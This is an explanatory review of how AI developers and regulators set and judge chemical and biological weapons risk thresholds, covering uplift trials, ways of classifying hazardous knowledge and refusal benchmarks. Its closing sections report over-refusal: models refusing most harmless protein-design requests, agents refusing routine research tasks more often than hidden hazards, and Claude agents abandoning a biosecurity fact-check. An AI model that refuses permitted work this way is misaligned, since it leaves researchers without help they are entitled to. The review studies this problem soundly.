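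SB 53 also sets a baseline. It excludes information that is publicly accessible in a substantially similar form from a source other than a foundation model. Unlike OpenAI's baseline, this one expands as scientists publish more. The exclusion does not cover information available only from a competitor's chatbot.

SB 53 covers much smaller harms than the companies' thresholds do. An attack like Aum Shinrikyo's in the Tokyo underground would probably meet the law's standard of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries. It would meet OpenAI's definition of severe harm only if enough of the thousands of injuries were grave, and it would be far below the scale of COVID-19 that CB-2 requires.

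The law requires large developers to publish and follow a framework that describes how they set thresholds for catastrophic risk, how they test for them and what protections they apply. Meeting the law's definition does not automatically trigger a particular safeguard. Because the legal definitions differ from their own, the companies have written separate documents to address them. OpenAI (2026) published its Frontier Governance Framework in May 2026 to cover SB 53 and the European rules, and kept the Preparedness Framework as the basis for its own decisions. Anthropic also handles legal definitions of catastrophic risk in a separate compliance framework.

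The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses a systemic risk, meaning one large enough to affect society as a whole, if its training took more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of California's figure. The accompanying Code of Practice, which developers can sign to show that they comply with the Act, requires signatories to assess risks including chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks and accidents. This includes the risk that a model significantly lowers the barriers for malicious actors or significantly increases the impact they can achieve.

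The European wording is broader than most company thresholds because either effect is enough. A model that helped no beginners but made an expert's weapon much more harmful would be covered. "Significantly" has no number here either. Under the Code, each developer is expected to define its own measurable levels of risk, mainly by what its models can do, and to decide which levels are acceptable.

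## How do developers decide that a model has reached the line?

Developers run automated tests first, bring in experts and run human trials if the model does well, and then make a judgement. In the best-documented cases, they added safeguards as a precaution because they could no longer rule out that a model could help someone with basic training make a known weapon, though they had not shown that it could. Decisions about the upper threshold, for new weapons, depend even more on judgement, because few tests measure the relevant abilities and developers cannot check in a laboratory whether a model's designs would work.

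### Ruling out and ruling in

Anthropic distinguishes "rule-out" tests from "rule-in" tests in its system card for Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4. A dangerous model ought to pass a rule-out test, so a low score shows that the model is below the threshold. A rule-in test is meant to show that a model has crossed the threshold. Rule-in tests are harder and more expensive to run, and usually involve a trial with people.

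Driving tests work in a similar way. An examiner can rule out a learner who fails the written test, but a learner who passes may still be unable to park, and only a road test can show that they can drive.

Most of Anthropic's tests for these two models were rule-out tests. Developers can run these tests on several versions of a model because they take few resources. A model that fails them needs little further study, but passing shows only that the model has some of the abilities an attacker would need.

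On its long planning tasks in virology, Anthropic treated a score below 50% as ruling out the lower threshold and a score above 80% as ruling it in. A score between the two, such as 65%, does neither, so the developer needs other evidence.

Rule-out tests stop being useful as models improve enough to pass them. Claude Sonnet 3.7 had already passed Anthropic's bar on the Virology Capabilities Test before Claude Opus 4 existed. Developers then rely more on uplift trials and on red-teaming, in which specialists try to get dangerous help from a model. Anthropic usually gives red-teamers and trial participants a version without safeguards, because it wants to know how much the model could help someone who got around them.

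Developers decide by judgment, without a formula for combining the results. According to Anthropic, its specialists write up the evidence, colleagues comment on it, and an executive called the Responsible Scaling Officer makes the final decision.

### Claude Opus 4

On May 22, 2025, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with its ASL-3 protections, which it had never used before, and the smaller Sonnet 4 with the weaker ASL-2 protections. The system card gives most of the evidence behind both decisions.

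The main human trial compared groups of 8 to 10 people, who had up to two days to write a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. One group had only basic internet resources, and the others also had a Claude model without safeguards. The consultancy Deloitte graded the plans, and average scores were 25% for the internet-only group, 42% for the Sonnet 4 group and 63% for the Opus 4 group. Anthropic reports the uplift from Opus 4 as 2.53 times, the ratio of the Opus 4 average to the internet-only average before rounding. Every participant still made at least one critical mistake.

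The table sets the two models against Anthropic's bars.

| Evidence | Bar | Opus 4 | Sonnet 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planning trial | Up to 2.8 times: acceptable risk; 5 times or more: significant additional risk | 2.53 times | 1.70 times |
| First virology task | Below 50% rules out; above 80% rules in | 83% | 55% |
| Second virology task | Same | 72% | 63.5% |
| Questions about biological weapons | Matching or beating experts on 27 of 33 | 17 | 17 |
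| Red-teaming by Deloitte | Experts' written judgement | Substantially more risk at some stages | Some improvement, too little to increase harm |

These results alone don't show whether a model has reached the threshold. Opus 4 was below the 2.8 bar in the trial and did no better than Sonnet 4 on the weapons questions. Sonnet 4 was in the undecided range on both virology tasks, yet Anthropic concluded that it was below the threshold. Opus 4 looked different because it had passed the rule-in bar on one virology task, the red-teamers were more worried about it, and its trial result of 2.53 was close to the bar.

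No model could have reached the trial's higher bar of 5 times the internet group's score, because that group averaged 25% and a perfect score is only four times that. Anthropic's alternative bar, a "raw uplift" of 0.8, was also out of reach if it means a rise of 80 percentage points, since 25 plus 80 is 105. Both bars would be reachable if the internet group scored 20% or less. The trial could therefore fail to rule out that a model had crossed the threshold, but it could not show that one had.

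### How uncertain was the 2.53?

Opus 4 would have been above the bar if one person in the internet group had scored 23 points lower, perhaps because of a bad day or a stricter grader. With the Opus 4 group still at 63%, the internet group would have had to average 22.5% instead of 25% for the ratio to reach 2.8. Across nine people, that is a difference of 22.5 points in total.

Anthropic gives a margin of 13 points either way for the internet and Opus 4 groups but doesn't define it. Suppose it is the standard deviation, which measures how much individual scores varied. The typical error in a group's average is then 13 divided by the square root of the number of people, or 13/3 = 4.3 points for a group of nine. Doubling this gives a rough 95% range for each average:

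- 16% to 34% for the internet group
- 54% to 72% for the Opus 4 group

Combining the two errors gives an uplift of roughly 1.7 to 3.7 times. If the 13 points are already a 95% margin for the average, the range widens to about 1.4 to 4.4 times. Opus 4 clearly helped people write better plans, but the trial was too small to show whether the uplift was above or below 2.8 times. The first method gives Sonnet 4 a range of about 1.1 to 2.5 times, which is below the bar. This gives some support to the different decisions about the two models, although Anthropic tested an earlier version of Sonnet 4 that was probably less capable.

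Anthropic also says it is unsure how well the results of written trials translate into real-world risk, a larger uncertainty that more participants would not remove. It relies on a probabilistic model to estimate that risk, and acknowledges that written trials are much weaker evidence than real attempts would be. The chemical part of the decision rested on even less evidence, since Anthropic ran no chemical tests of its own and relied on analysis by AISI and its American counterpart.

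### Why Anthropic applied safeguards anyway

According to *Activating ASL3 protections*, Anthropic's policy at the time required stronger protections both for models that had reached a threshold and for models the company had not yet shown to be far enough below one. Anthropic said it had not determined whether Opus 4 needed the stronger protections.

This was a reasonable rule given how little the trial could show. If Anthropic had applied the safeguards unnecessarily, it would have blocked some legitimate questions and spent money on filters and security, but wrongly leaving them off might have helped someone cause an irreversible catastrophe.

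Press coverage of the decision varied. Jared Kaplan, one of Anthropic's founders, told Time in *New Claude Model Triggers Stricter Safeguards at Anthropic* that people did significantly better with Opus 4 than with Google search or earlier models. The Stack's *Claude 4 of blackmail bioweapons and bad code* concluded from the same system card that the risks remained low, and suggested that a cynic might see some marketing value in the warning. The trial supports both readings of the risk, because people wrote much better plans with the model but every plan had at least one critical mistake. It is hard to test whether marketing played a part, but Anthropic did take on real burdens by applying the protections.

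Anthropic has still not settled the question it left open in May 2025. In its June 2026 system card for Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic writes that it is difficult to say with full confidence whether a model passes the lower threshold, now called CB-1. It treats a new model of this strength as CB-1 unless there is compelling evidence otherwise. The provisional decision has become normal practice, so Anthropic has little reason to run the large trial that could settle the question.

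### OpenAI and Google DeepMind

In July 2025, OpenAI treated ChatGPT agent, which could browse the web and operate a computer, as having High capability in biology and turned on the matching safeguards. It did so without definitive evidence that the agent could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm. Google DeepMind's Gemini 3 Pro reached the company's alert threshold, but that alone did not put it at the critical capability level.

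Trials with people were rare at this stage. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Human uplift trials* (2025) compared seven developers in July 2025 and listed such a trial only for Anthropic. OpenAI's GPT-4 trial evidently did not count, perhaps because it was more than a year old and newer models had surpassed the one it used. Ho and Berg (2025) found in *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk of developing bioweapons?* that developers relied heavily on benchmarks and often published too little about their other tests for outsiders to interpret them.

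### Mythos Preview and trials with trained biologists

In April 2026 Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview to a small number of partners and withheld a general release because of the model's ability to attack computer systems, not because of its biology results. By then Anthropic was running its trials with people who had doctorates in biology rather than with novices.

In the larger of two trials, Anthropic gave biologists with no background in weapons or biodefence 16 hours to write a complete procedure for recovering a virus from synthetic DNA. Graders used a 96-point marking scheme with 18 critical points, and a mistake on any of those would have made the whole procedure fail. The task was difficult, but scientists had already published how to do it, so the results bear mainly on CB-1.

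| Group | People or runs | Average critical mistakes (of 18) |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview | 12 | 4.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 10 | 6.6 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 (earlier trial) | 10 | 5.6 |
| Mythos Preview working alone | 5 | 4.0 |

Anthropic would have considered the result notable if people with the model had averaged fewer than 1.8 critical mistakes, which is 10% of the 18 points. If each point had an independent 10% chance of a mistake, about 15% of the procedures would have no critical mistakes (0.9 to the 18th power). With an average of 4.3 mistakes, fewer than 1% would have none. Mistakes are not independent, but this calculation shows why the average can improve a lot while almost nobody produces a procedure that works. Nobody produced a complete one, and the best attempt with Mythos Preview had two critical mistakes.

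People with Mythos Preview scored significantly higher than a control group of six who had only the internet, but the size of the difference is less certain. One reading of the chart in the system card gives average scores of 0.64 with the model and 0.37 with the internet alone, which would be a ratio of 1.7. *Section 2*, an independent summary of the card, gives the control score as 0.27, which would raise the ratio to 2.4. The two readings may refer to different control groups, because the chart also includes the earlier Opus 4.5 trial, which had its own. Neither ratio would be precise with only six people in the newer control group.

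The comparison between models is also rough. People using Opus 4.5 made fewer critical mistakes than people using its successor, Opus 4.6, perhaps because they could spread their 16 hours over four days instead of three, or because the participants differed. If the set-up or chance can shift the result by one critical mistake, the 2.3 fewer critical mistakes made with Mythos Preview than with Opus 4.6 may overstate or understate the real improvement.

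For the upper threshold, CB-2, Anthropic relied more on experts' opinions. Ten biologists used Mythos Preview to write plans for a catastrophic biological attack. Anthropic looked for even one plan that graders thought could credibly work and owed a lot to the model, but found none. The trial had no comparison group working without the model, so the graders had to judge how much the model had contributed.

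More than a dozen specialists also red-teamed the model and rated its help on Anthropic's 0-to-4 scale. Anthropic's bar for CB-1 was a median rating of 2, meaning specific help that saves an expert meaningful time, and the model's median was exactly 2. For CB-2, at least a third of the experts, and no fewer than three, would have had to rate it 4, and none did. The experts thought the model was good at combining published research but poor at telling workable ideas from unworkable ones. It sometimes elaborated on a user's hopeless plan without objecting.

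### Mythos 5: close to the upper threshold

Two months later, Anthropic concluded that Claude Mythos 5 was also below CB-2, but said this judgement was much less clear than for earlier models. Anthropic thinks the model could probably speed up well-resourced expert teams working on new biological weapons and materially improve their chances of success. It still placed the model below the threshold because it believes the model cannot replace most kinds of world-class expertise.

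The strongest opposing evidence came from a harmless crop-protection exercise. Six biologists with doctorates, each paired with an expert in using language models, had 16 hours to design a way to make a crop resistant to a hypothetical disease. Three were specialists in plant disease and three were general microbiologists. Two of the three generalist teams beat all three specialist teams on both scientific quality and feasibility.

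Anthropic takes this as a sign that access to Mythos 5 cancelled out the specialists' advantage. That is possible, but every team used the model, so it is unknown whether the specialists would have won without it. Six teams are also too few to separate the effect of expertise from ordinary differences between people. If the ranking were pure luck, generalists would take the top two places one time in five.

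Expert graders estimated that the same work would have taken 40 to 95 working days without AI, with an average of 72.5. Sixteen hours is two working days, so the teams would have been about 36 times as fast. That speedup is based on the graders' guess about how long people would have taken, and it covers only writing a plan, not making it work.

Mythos 5 did well on one of the few relevant tests with a demanding human comparison. Dyno Therapeutics, a gene therapy company, had given 57 skilled job-market candidates and other professionals a set of unpublished RNA measurements and asked them to predict further results and design better sequences. Mythos 5 made better predictions than 90% of them, and in one of its eight attempts it designed a sequence better than any of theirs. Anthropic regards this ability as necessary for designing new biological agents but far from sufficient.

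The evidence that the model had not reached CB-2 came mostly from people who had used it on open-ended problems. The model rarely produced an idea that reviewers thought was new, and it tended to make designs too complicated. External red-teamers noticed that it often spotted a scientific flaw in a request and then carried out the request anyway. In another trial, five teams of three, each with a biologist, an operational expert and a skilled user of language models, wrote plans for catastrophic attacks. Close examination found critical gaps in every plan.

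By this time Anthropic was also running its own chemical trial, in which seven chemists used the model and three used only the internet. Those with the model did significantly better, though three people are a very small comparison group. Specialists who tested the model in chemistry rated its help at or near a specialist's level, higher than the median rating in biology, but they also found basic arithmetic mistakes. Even so, this was more evidence than Anthropic had for chemistry in 2025.

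Anthropic used judgement in interpreting test scores rather than applying its numerical bars mechanically. Mythos 5 scored 0.77 on one of the long virology tasks, just under Anthropic's bar of 0.80 and below the scores of two earlier models. Anthropic attributed this to shorter answers that skipped small steps, not to lower capability. It also gave less weight to strong test results because models tend to do worse in real work than on well-defined tasks. Both judgements are plausible, but the first makes the model look more dangerous and the second less, and outsiders can't check how much weight Anthropic gave each.

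Anthropic again added safeguards without deciding that the model had crossed the threshold. It released the model to the public as Claude Fable 5, with filters that pass requests involving advanced biology to a weaker model, and planned to give vetted researchers access to the model's full abilities. It thought a determined, well-resourced state might still have a significant chance of gaining access to them, for example by stealing the model. It rated the risk from new weapons as low but higher than for any previous model. Anthropic released the next version in the same two forms in September 2026, as Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1. Claude Opus 5.5, released later that month, is also at CB-1 but not CB-2.

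### Developers grade their own models

The main criticism of these decisions is that the company that wants to release a model also chooses the tests, sets the bars and interprets the results. Some of the bars and results are secret. Anthropic's handling of CB-2 in the spring of 2026 is the strongest example of flexible judgement.

In the April card for Mythos Preview, Anthropic admitted that, on a very literal reading of the February wording, that model and many others already gave expert-backed teams significant help by making people more productive in general. Anthropic said it had meant much greater help, comparable to constant access to a world-leading expert, and that it would probably revise the wording. It did so in May, and in June it judged Mythos 5 to be just below the revised threshold.

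The April statement supports Anthropic's claim that the May change was a clarification, at least on the amount of help required, because Anthropic had published its stricter reading before it released Mythos 5. But it had also concluded that Mythos 5 could materially improve an expert team's chances of success. Most people would call that significant help, so under the February wording the decision would have depended mainly on how destructive the weapons could be. A rule does not tightly constrain a company if the company can explain what the rule meant after a model has met its literal wording.

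Anthropic has not always used this flexibility in its own favour. In 2025 it applied stronger protections to a model that was below its own 2.8 threshold. It also added filters for advanced biology to Mythos 5, even though it had decided that CB-2 did not apply. The safeguards therefore depended less on the official decision than the argument over wording might suggest. Still, governments and other developers would have learned something important from a formal finding that a model had crossed CB-2.

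Anthropic replies in part that some results are too sensitive to publish. It said in 2025 that it shared its complete assessment with its external red-teaming and testing partners. The system card for Claude Opus 4.5, published later that year, also lists red-teaming with CAISI, the US government's centre for testing AI. Anthropic also says that models now do so well on objectively scored tests that it has little left to rely on except judgement, which it considers a weakness. Even OpenAI's numerical thresholds for biological prediction are based partly on expert opinion.

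Most outsiders can only examine the documents. In *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, researchers at Simula, a Norwegian research institute, compared the Mythos 5 card with earlier cards and with those of OpenAI and Google. They assessed how transparent and verifiable the reporting was but did not test the models.

A more detailed outside check covers the successor model. Judging by the published evidence, *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1* agrees with Anthropic that the model is unlikely to have crossed CB-2, but objects to how the company reached that conclusion. The company relied heavily on a small number of experts, perhaps fewer than ten in some exercises and only three for chemistry.

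The reviewers also suspect that the RNA test underestimates the model. People had two to three hours, worth $300 to $750 at the reviewers' estimate of $150 to $250 an hour. The model had an allowance of text that would cost about $50, plus the use of a specialised chip. Equal spending isn't obviously a fair standard, but the reviewers make a good suggestion that Anthropic show how the score changes as the allowance grows, because if the score is still rising at the limit, the published figure is too low.

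Their most serious complaint is that Anthropic reported no outside assessment of Mythos 5.1's chemical and biological abilities, although it had given outside testers a near-final version to examine other risks. They want an independent assessor to see the private data, ask follow-up questions and publish a conclusion. As an example, they cite a SecureBio report on one of Anthropic's earlier risk assessments.

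An outsider with this kind of access may be less easily persuaded than the company. METR, a non-profit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, saw private material when it examined Anthropic's February 2026 argument that its models posed very little risk by automating research. In its *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, METR found that Anthropic had not adequately supported its conclusion. The review did not cover biology.

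Anthropic published its next Risk Report on August 14, 2026. It rated the risks from known and new weapons as low, with substantial uncertainty about new ones, according to a summary on Webull. It also disclosed an unreleased model more capable than Mythos 5, as SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026) reports. In his commentary on the document, *Anthropic Risk Report*, Zvi Mowshowitz complains that Anthropic concedes versions of his objections at several points but leaves its conclusions unchanged.

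The same report revealed a failure in the safeguards. For eleven months, from May 2025 to April 2026, Anthropic's biological-weapons filters did not run on conversations with its contractors, about 133 million in all, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. Anthropic fixed the problem and found no evidence of misuse, but acknowledged that there could be similar gaps elsewhere. The failure matters for every decision since Opus 4 because Anthropic's case for releasing models that might be at CB-1 is that its safeguards keep the risk low.

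## Can hazardous knowledge be told apart from ordinary biology and chemistry?

Hazardous knowledge can only partly be told apart from ordinary biology and chemistry. Specialists can agree on a small core of material that almost nobody needs, and on a vast amount of ordinary science that should stay open to everyone, but no rule reliably sorts the material in between. Developers still have to draw a line, because a filter must either block a question or let it through. They can base that line on the agent involved, the type of experiment, what the answer would enable, or who is asking.

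### Lists of agents and chemicals

Governments have long controlled dangerous materials by listing them. The US Federal Select Agent Program lists pathogens and toxins that laboratories may keep only if they register. The Australia Group, an informal group of governments, maintains common lists of pathogens, chemicals and equipment whose export its members control. The Chemical Weapons Convention sorts chemicals into three schedules, from substances with almost no peaceful use to ones that industry makes in bulk.

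A supplier can check an order against a list in seconds, and two people who check the same order will usually agree. Pannu, Bloomfield and colleagues accept in *Dual-use capabilities of concern of biological AI models* (2025) that lists remain useful for controlling access to whole organisms.

Lists work less well for information. A question about the history of anthrax vaccines is harmless even though it mentions a listed agent. The answer to a question about a general laboratory method may be very useful to an attacker, even if the question mentions no agent. Lists also go out of date. Greenbaum (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Biosecurity*, points out that a list of dangerous genetic sequences is obsolete once a model can design an unlisted sequence with the same function.

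Lists of dangerous chemicals can be incomplete. The nerve agent that attackers used in Salisbury, England, in 2018 belonged to the Novichok family, which member states didn't add to the Chemical Weapons Convention's schedules until the following year. The attack was illegal anyway, because the convention defines a chemical weapon mainly by purpose, so almost any toxic chemical counts if someone means to harm people with it. This definition covers chemicals missing from the schedules, but a language model can't apply it to a question without knowing why the person is asking.

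### Types of experiment

Whether research falls under US dual-use rules depends on what scientists are trying to do as well as what they are working on. The government's 2012 policy covered 15 agents and toxins and seven types of experiment, such as making a pathogen easier to transmit. Research counted as "dual-use research of concern" only if it involved both a listed agent or toxin and a listed type of experiment.

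A 2024 policy widened this and split it into two categories, which Pannu and colleagues set out in full. Category 1 covered nine experimental outcomes, including greater toxicity, a change in which species a pathogen can infect, and resistance to treatment. It still applied only to listed agents, but the list was longer. Category 2 covered pathogens that could cause a pandemic, whatever organism the researchers started from. Its four outcomes were greater transmissibility in humans, greater virulence, better evasion of immunity, and creating or handling certain pandemic pathogens. The government also recommended oversight of computer models that could help design such agents.

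On May 5, 2025, the day before the 2024 policy was due to take effect, President Trump signed an executive order that gave officials 120 days to revise or replace it. Until a new policy was ready, the order paused federal funding for "dangerous gain-of-function research", meaning work that makes an infectious agent or toxin more harmful or more transmissible. It ended such funding entirely in China and other countries of concern. The order defines this research by seven outcomes, without a list of agents, and the work must also be capable of causing significant harm to society.

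If a laboratory made an unlisted animal virus spread more easily between people, the 2012 policy would not cover the experiment, but Category 2 of the 2024 policy and the executive order would. Rules based on experiments can therefore cover a pathogen that nobody had thought to list.

They also require a prediction, since scientists often don't know what an experiment will produce until they do it. Work done for a legitimate reason, such as developing a vaccine, can still fall into the category.

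These rules are even harder to apply to a chatbot. Governments wrote them for whole projects that have a written plan and an institution to review it, but a chatbot may receive only one question about a routine step. The rules also cover only pathogens and toxins, so they leave out most of chemistry.

### What the information enables

Pannu and colleagues want evaluators to judge AI systems by "capabilities of concern", meaning what a system would let someone do. For each outcome in the 2024 policy, they describe an AI capability that could help produce it, such as designing genome changes that would affect how a pathogen spreads. When they wrote, scientists had fully achieved and validated only one of their examples.

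This approach follows the harm more closely than a list does. A model that recites facts about a listed virus would raise little concern, while one that could make an unlisted virus more dangerous would raise a lot. But capabilities are harder to check than names on a list, because they have to be tested and nobody can safely run the most convincing test. The US government has asked for "peaceful proxy" tests, which use harmless substitutes, but evaluators then have to show that success on the substitute predicts success on the real task. Pannu and colleagues would start with capabilities that could lead to a pandemic, which leaves chemical weapons for later.

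Some of the same researchers have applied this reasoning to the training data of biological AI models. *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern* (Bloomfield, Berke and colleagues, 2026) proposes five biosecurity data levels.

| Level | What an AI system could learn from the data |
|---|---|
| BDL-0 | Anything not covered below; most biological data, with no restrictions |
| BDL-1 | General patterns in the genomes and proteins of viruses that infect animals, plants and other complex organisms |
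| BDL-2 | How viruses that could cause pandemics in animals cross between species, survive outside a host or escape detection |
| BDL-3 | What makes viruses likely to infect humans more transmissible, more harmful or harder to treat |
| BDL-4 | Which changes would make possible pandemic viruses worse than their known natural forms |

Restrictions would apply to newly created data and tighten at higher levels. Sensitive data could be kept in a "trusted research environment", where approved scientists submit programs to run on the data and receive only checked results. The Cognitive Revolution's *Bioinfohazards* estimates that the proposal would restrict about 1% of biological data.

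A data set is easier to classify than a conversation because someone can inspect it before releasing it. But Bloomfield and colleagues describe their levels as hypotheses that still need testing. The levels are based on the assumptions that a model's abilities stay close to the kind of data it learned from and that laboratory measurements of how viruses behave are especially important. Yet several models already predict viral fitness from genetic sequences alone. If models can infer level 3 or 4 knowledge from level 1 data, the boundaries between levels are in the wrong places. The proposal also does little about language models that learn virology from articles and textbooks.

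Jassi Pannu, who worked on both proposals, told Axios in *AI's big biosecurity blind spot* (2026) that developers have no expert-backed guidance on which data pose meaningful risks. Some developers make their best guess and voluntarily leave out viral data.

### Sorting questions into three sets

SecureBio's *BioTIER*, released in July 2026, is a detailed attempt to draw the line for language models. Fifteen specialists with doctorates wrote 542 prompts by hand and put them through three rounds of review. They sorted the prompts into three sets:

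- **Catastrophe Avoidance** has 249 prompts on a narrow range of the most dangerous topics. Models should refuse these for almost everyone, with an exception for specially vetted researchers who check whether safeguards work.
- **Biomedical DURC** (dual-use research of concern) has 149 prompts. Models should refuse them for the general public but answer verified scientists whose institutions oversee their work.
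- **Related Biology** has 144 prompts that models should always answer. Ten of its 24 themes are deliberately close to the boundary, such as general questions about virology, biosafety and biological weapons.

The scheme combines all four ways of separating hazardous knowledge from ordinary biology and chemistry. It sorts questions mainly by topic and by what an answer would enable, and it tags those that involve listed agents. How the middle set is handled depends on who the user is. The writers varied the tone and wording so that a model could not do well just by reacting to alarming words.

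SecureBio gave each prompt ten times to each of 52 models, with an ordinary user's access. The refusal score is the share of the 398 prompts in the first two sets that a model refused, and the permission score is the share of the other 144 that it answered. Both scores matter because a model that refused everything would get a perfect refusal score but be useless to biologists. The table gives results for six of the models. Where SecureBio did a second run in July, the refusal score comes from that run.

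| Model | Refusal score, first run | Refusal score, July | Permission score, first run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 96.4% | not repeated | 76.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 95.5% | not repeated | 78.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 94.9% | 95.0% | 86% to 89% |
| Grok 4.20 | 80.2% | 68.0% | 95% to 98% |
| GPT-5.5 | 67.2% | 52.3% | about 98% or more |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 45.5% | 73.5% | about 98% or more |

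Across all 52 models, refusal scores ranged from 5.6% to 96.4%, while most permission scores were above 98%. The models that refused the largest share of dangerous material also refused the largest share of harmless material, but mainly on topics near the boundary between the two. Because the test contains so many of these borderline topics, a permission score of 76% does not mean that a model refuses a quarter of ordinary biology questions.

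Gemini's refusal score rose by 28 points between the two runs, while its permission score changed by no more than about two. A developer can therefore make a model refuse much more hazardous material without refusing much harmless material, at least up to a point. The models with large losses in permission score have refusal scores above 90%, and nobody has yet shown that a model can score that high without such losses.

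A middling refusal score is hard to interpret. A model that refused all 249 of the most dangerous prompts and answered all 149 in the middle set would score 63%, close to GPT-5.5's first result. A model that refused 63% of each set would get the same score but be much more worrying. The score also does not measure whether an answer was correct or would help anyone.

Developers don't agree on where the boundary is. Only 10 of the 398 prompts were refused by every model consistently, meaning at least seven times out of ten. The specialists did agree on all 398, but a prompt was included only if they reached consensus. That requirement makes the labels more trustworthy, but it probably also removed some of the hardest cases.

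### Harmless facts that add up

Pieces of information that reveal little separately can be dangerous together, a problem that people who handle classified documents call aggregation. For example, a burglar could work out when and how to enter a house after hearing from one neighbour that the family is away, from another that the dog has gone with them, and from a third that the back window doesn't close. *Forbidden Science* (Noever and McKee, 2025) applies this idea to language models. *From capability uplift to capability governance* extends it to whole systems, where the concern is what data, models and laboratory equipment can do in combination.

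Reviewing every combination of facts is impossible. Twenty facts make 190 pairs and 1,140 groups of three, and a filter that checks one question at a time evaluates none of these combinations. *BioTIER* tests only single questions, so even a perfect score would not show that a model can recognise a dangerous pattern over a long conversation.

Facts that are harmless alone can be hazardous in combination, but this does not make all of biology hazardous. A beginner who has 20 correct facts but no plan may be no closer to a weapon than before. The plan that connects the facts can be more dangerous than any single fact, and developers have a better chance of recognising a plan than of guarding every fact that might go into one.

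Noever and McKee, who tested models such as GPT-3.5, thought that language models were in one way safer than search engines, because they tended to leave out technical details or get them wrong, while a search engine takes users straight to the source. Current models do so well on troubleshooting questions that developers can no longer count on these omissions and errors as a safeguard.

### One answer, different users

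The same explanation of why cells are dying in a dish might help a cancer researcher, a student studying for an exam, or an attacker stuck at that step, and a reader couldn't tell from the text of the answer which of them it was for. *Dual-use artificial intelligence and biology* gives a similar example of a specialised tool, a model that designs antibodies against influenza but could also help someone who wanted a virus to attach better to human cells.

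How much an answer helps a user also depends on what that user already knows, so a developer that rates the answer's hazard is guessing what its readers know.

### A boundary that moves

Scientific progress can make harmless information hazardous. A table of genetic sequences may be of little use to an attacker until someone builds a model that can use it to predict how a virus will behave. Information can also become less worth guarding, because once a technique is in every textbook, a language model doesn't protect anyone by refusing to explain it.

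An epidemic can shift the boundary between hazardous and ordinary knowledge within days. In *Would data access controls have slowed the COVID-19 response?* (2026), Turner notes that much of the early research on the coronavirus, including studies of how its mutations affected infection and immunity, might have fallen into level 3 or 4 of the proposed data levels. Bloomfield and colleagues would lift restrictions during a serious outbreak. But scientists shared the first genome on January 10, 2020, and vaccine developers were using early data before the World Health Organization declared a pandemic in March. An expert panel would have had to grant the exception before anyone knew how serious the outbreak was.

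Turner supports the proposal and wants the exception to be fast. One way might be to lift restrictions automatically when a new human disease appears and let the panel reimpose them later. But this would release data about a dangerous virus just when the data might be most useful to an attacker. Turner admits that the cases for openness and for restriction are strongest at the same time.

### The cost of drawing the line too widely

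Over-refusal is a model's refusal to answer a legitimate question. The most careful measurements of its effect on biology come from *RefusalBench* (Weidener, Brkić and colleagues, 2026). The benchmark contains 47 groups of three protein-design requests that are as alike as possible except for the target. The three targets in each group are a harmless human protein, a protein from a more dangerous organism, and either a toxin or a protein from an officially listed agent.

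The 19 models in the study refused an average of 20.0% of the harmless requests, but their rates varied widely. Kimi K2.6, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, refused 91.5%, Claude Opus 4.7 refused 76.6% and GPT-5.5 refused 57.9%, while most of the others refused fewer than 7%. Refusal rates also varied by task. The four Claude models refused about 10% of requests to predict the structure of a harmless human protein and about 84% of requests to design an enzyme.

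Models that refused more requests did not always catch more of the risky ones. Claude Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7 both refused every request in the riskiest group, but Opus 4.7 refused more than twice as many of the harmless ones. Weidener and colleagues measure how well a model tells the groups apart by subtracting its refusal rate on harmless requests from its refusal rate on the riskiest ones. Opus 4.7 refused 76.6% of the harmless requests, so it scores about 23 points. Grok 4.20 refused 81.7% of the riskiest requests and only 3.0% of the harmless ones, for a score of about 79, the best in the study.

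That ranking depends on official lists and shares their faults. For example, a model loses points for helping to design a protein that attaches to a listed toxin, even though this may be the first step towards an antidote. Grok's score shows that it can follow the lists closely, but not necessarily that it can recognise danger.

*BioSecBench-Refusal* (Wintermute, Bhasin and colleagues, 2026) tested whether AI agents recognise danger when a task's wording gives no clue. The agents were given 61 routine tasks adapted from published research and 46 invented tasks that sounded ordinary but hid a biological hazard in the attached data. Across 16 combinations of model and software, agents refused between 7% and 74% of the routine tasks and between 1% and 62% of the hazardous ones. Nearly every combination refused routine tasks at a higher rate than hazardous ones.

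Filters that react to words would produce this pattern, since published research on viruses is full of alarming terms and the task writers had kept them out of the hazardous tasks. Most refusals came from filters that blocked the request before the model could examine the data. The comparison is somewhat unfair because the hazardous tasks were designed to get past the filters. Wintermute and colleagues also don't claim that their routine tasks are perfectly safe. Still, refusing more routine work evidently doesn't guarantee that a filter catches hidden hazards.

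Asking agents to judge the tasks instead of doing them improved detection only slightly. GPT-5.5 and Grok identified between 14.5% and 19.6% of the hazards, compared with 13% before. But GPT-5.5's refusals of routine, legitimate tasks also rose from 4% to 20%, not counting refusals by the filter.

The evidence on chemistry is older and narrower. Noever and McKee wrote 512 prompts, partly in response to an Anthropic model that would not discuss chemical methods for recycling plastic. Of these prompts, 86% were about controlled substances, including medicines. Claude 3.5 Sonnet refused 73% of the prompts, GPT-3.5 refused 10%, and a Mistral model refused none. None of these models is current, and responses to questions about drugs are weak evidence of how models handle the chemistry of weapons.

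Over-refusal does more harm when a model works as an agent, because one refusal can stop a whole project. If a model has a 5% chance of wrongly refusing each harmless step, independently at each step, it will get through a 20-step project without a refusal only 36% of the time (0.95 to the 20th power).

Turner encountered over-refusal when he used a group of Claude agents to check the facts and figures in his review of AI and biosecurity. The agents worked well at first, but then nearly every model he tried refused because of the subject matter, and he finished the checking by hand. This is only one account, but it shows that over-refusal can hinder people who work on preventing misuse.

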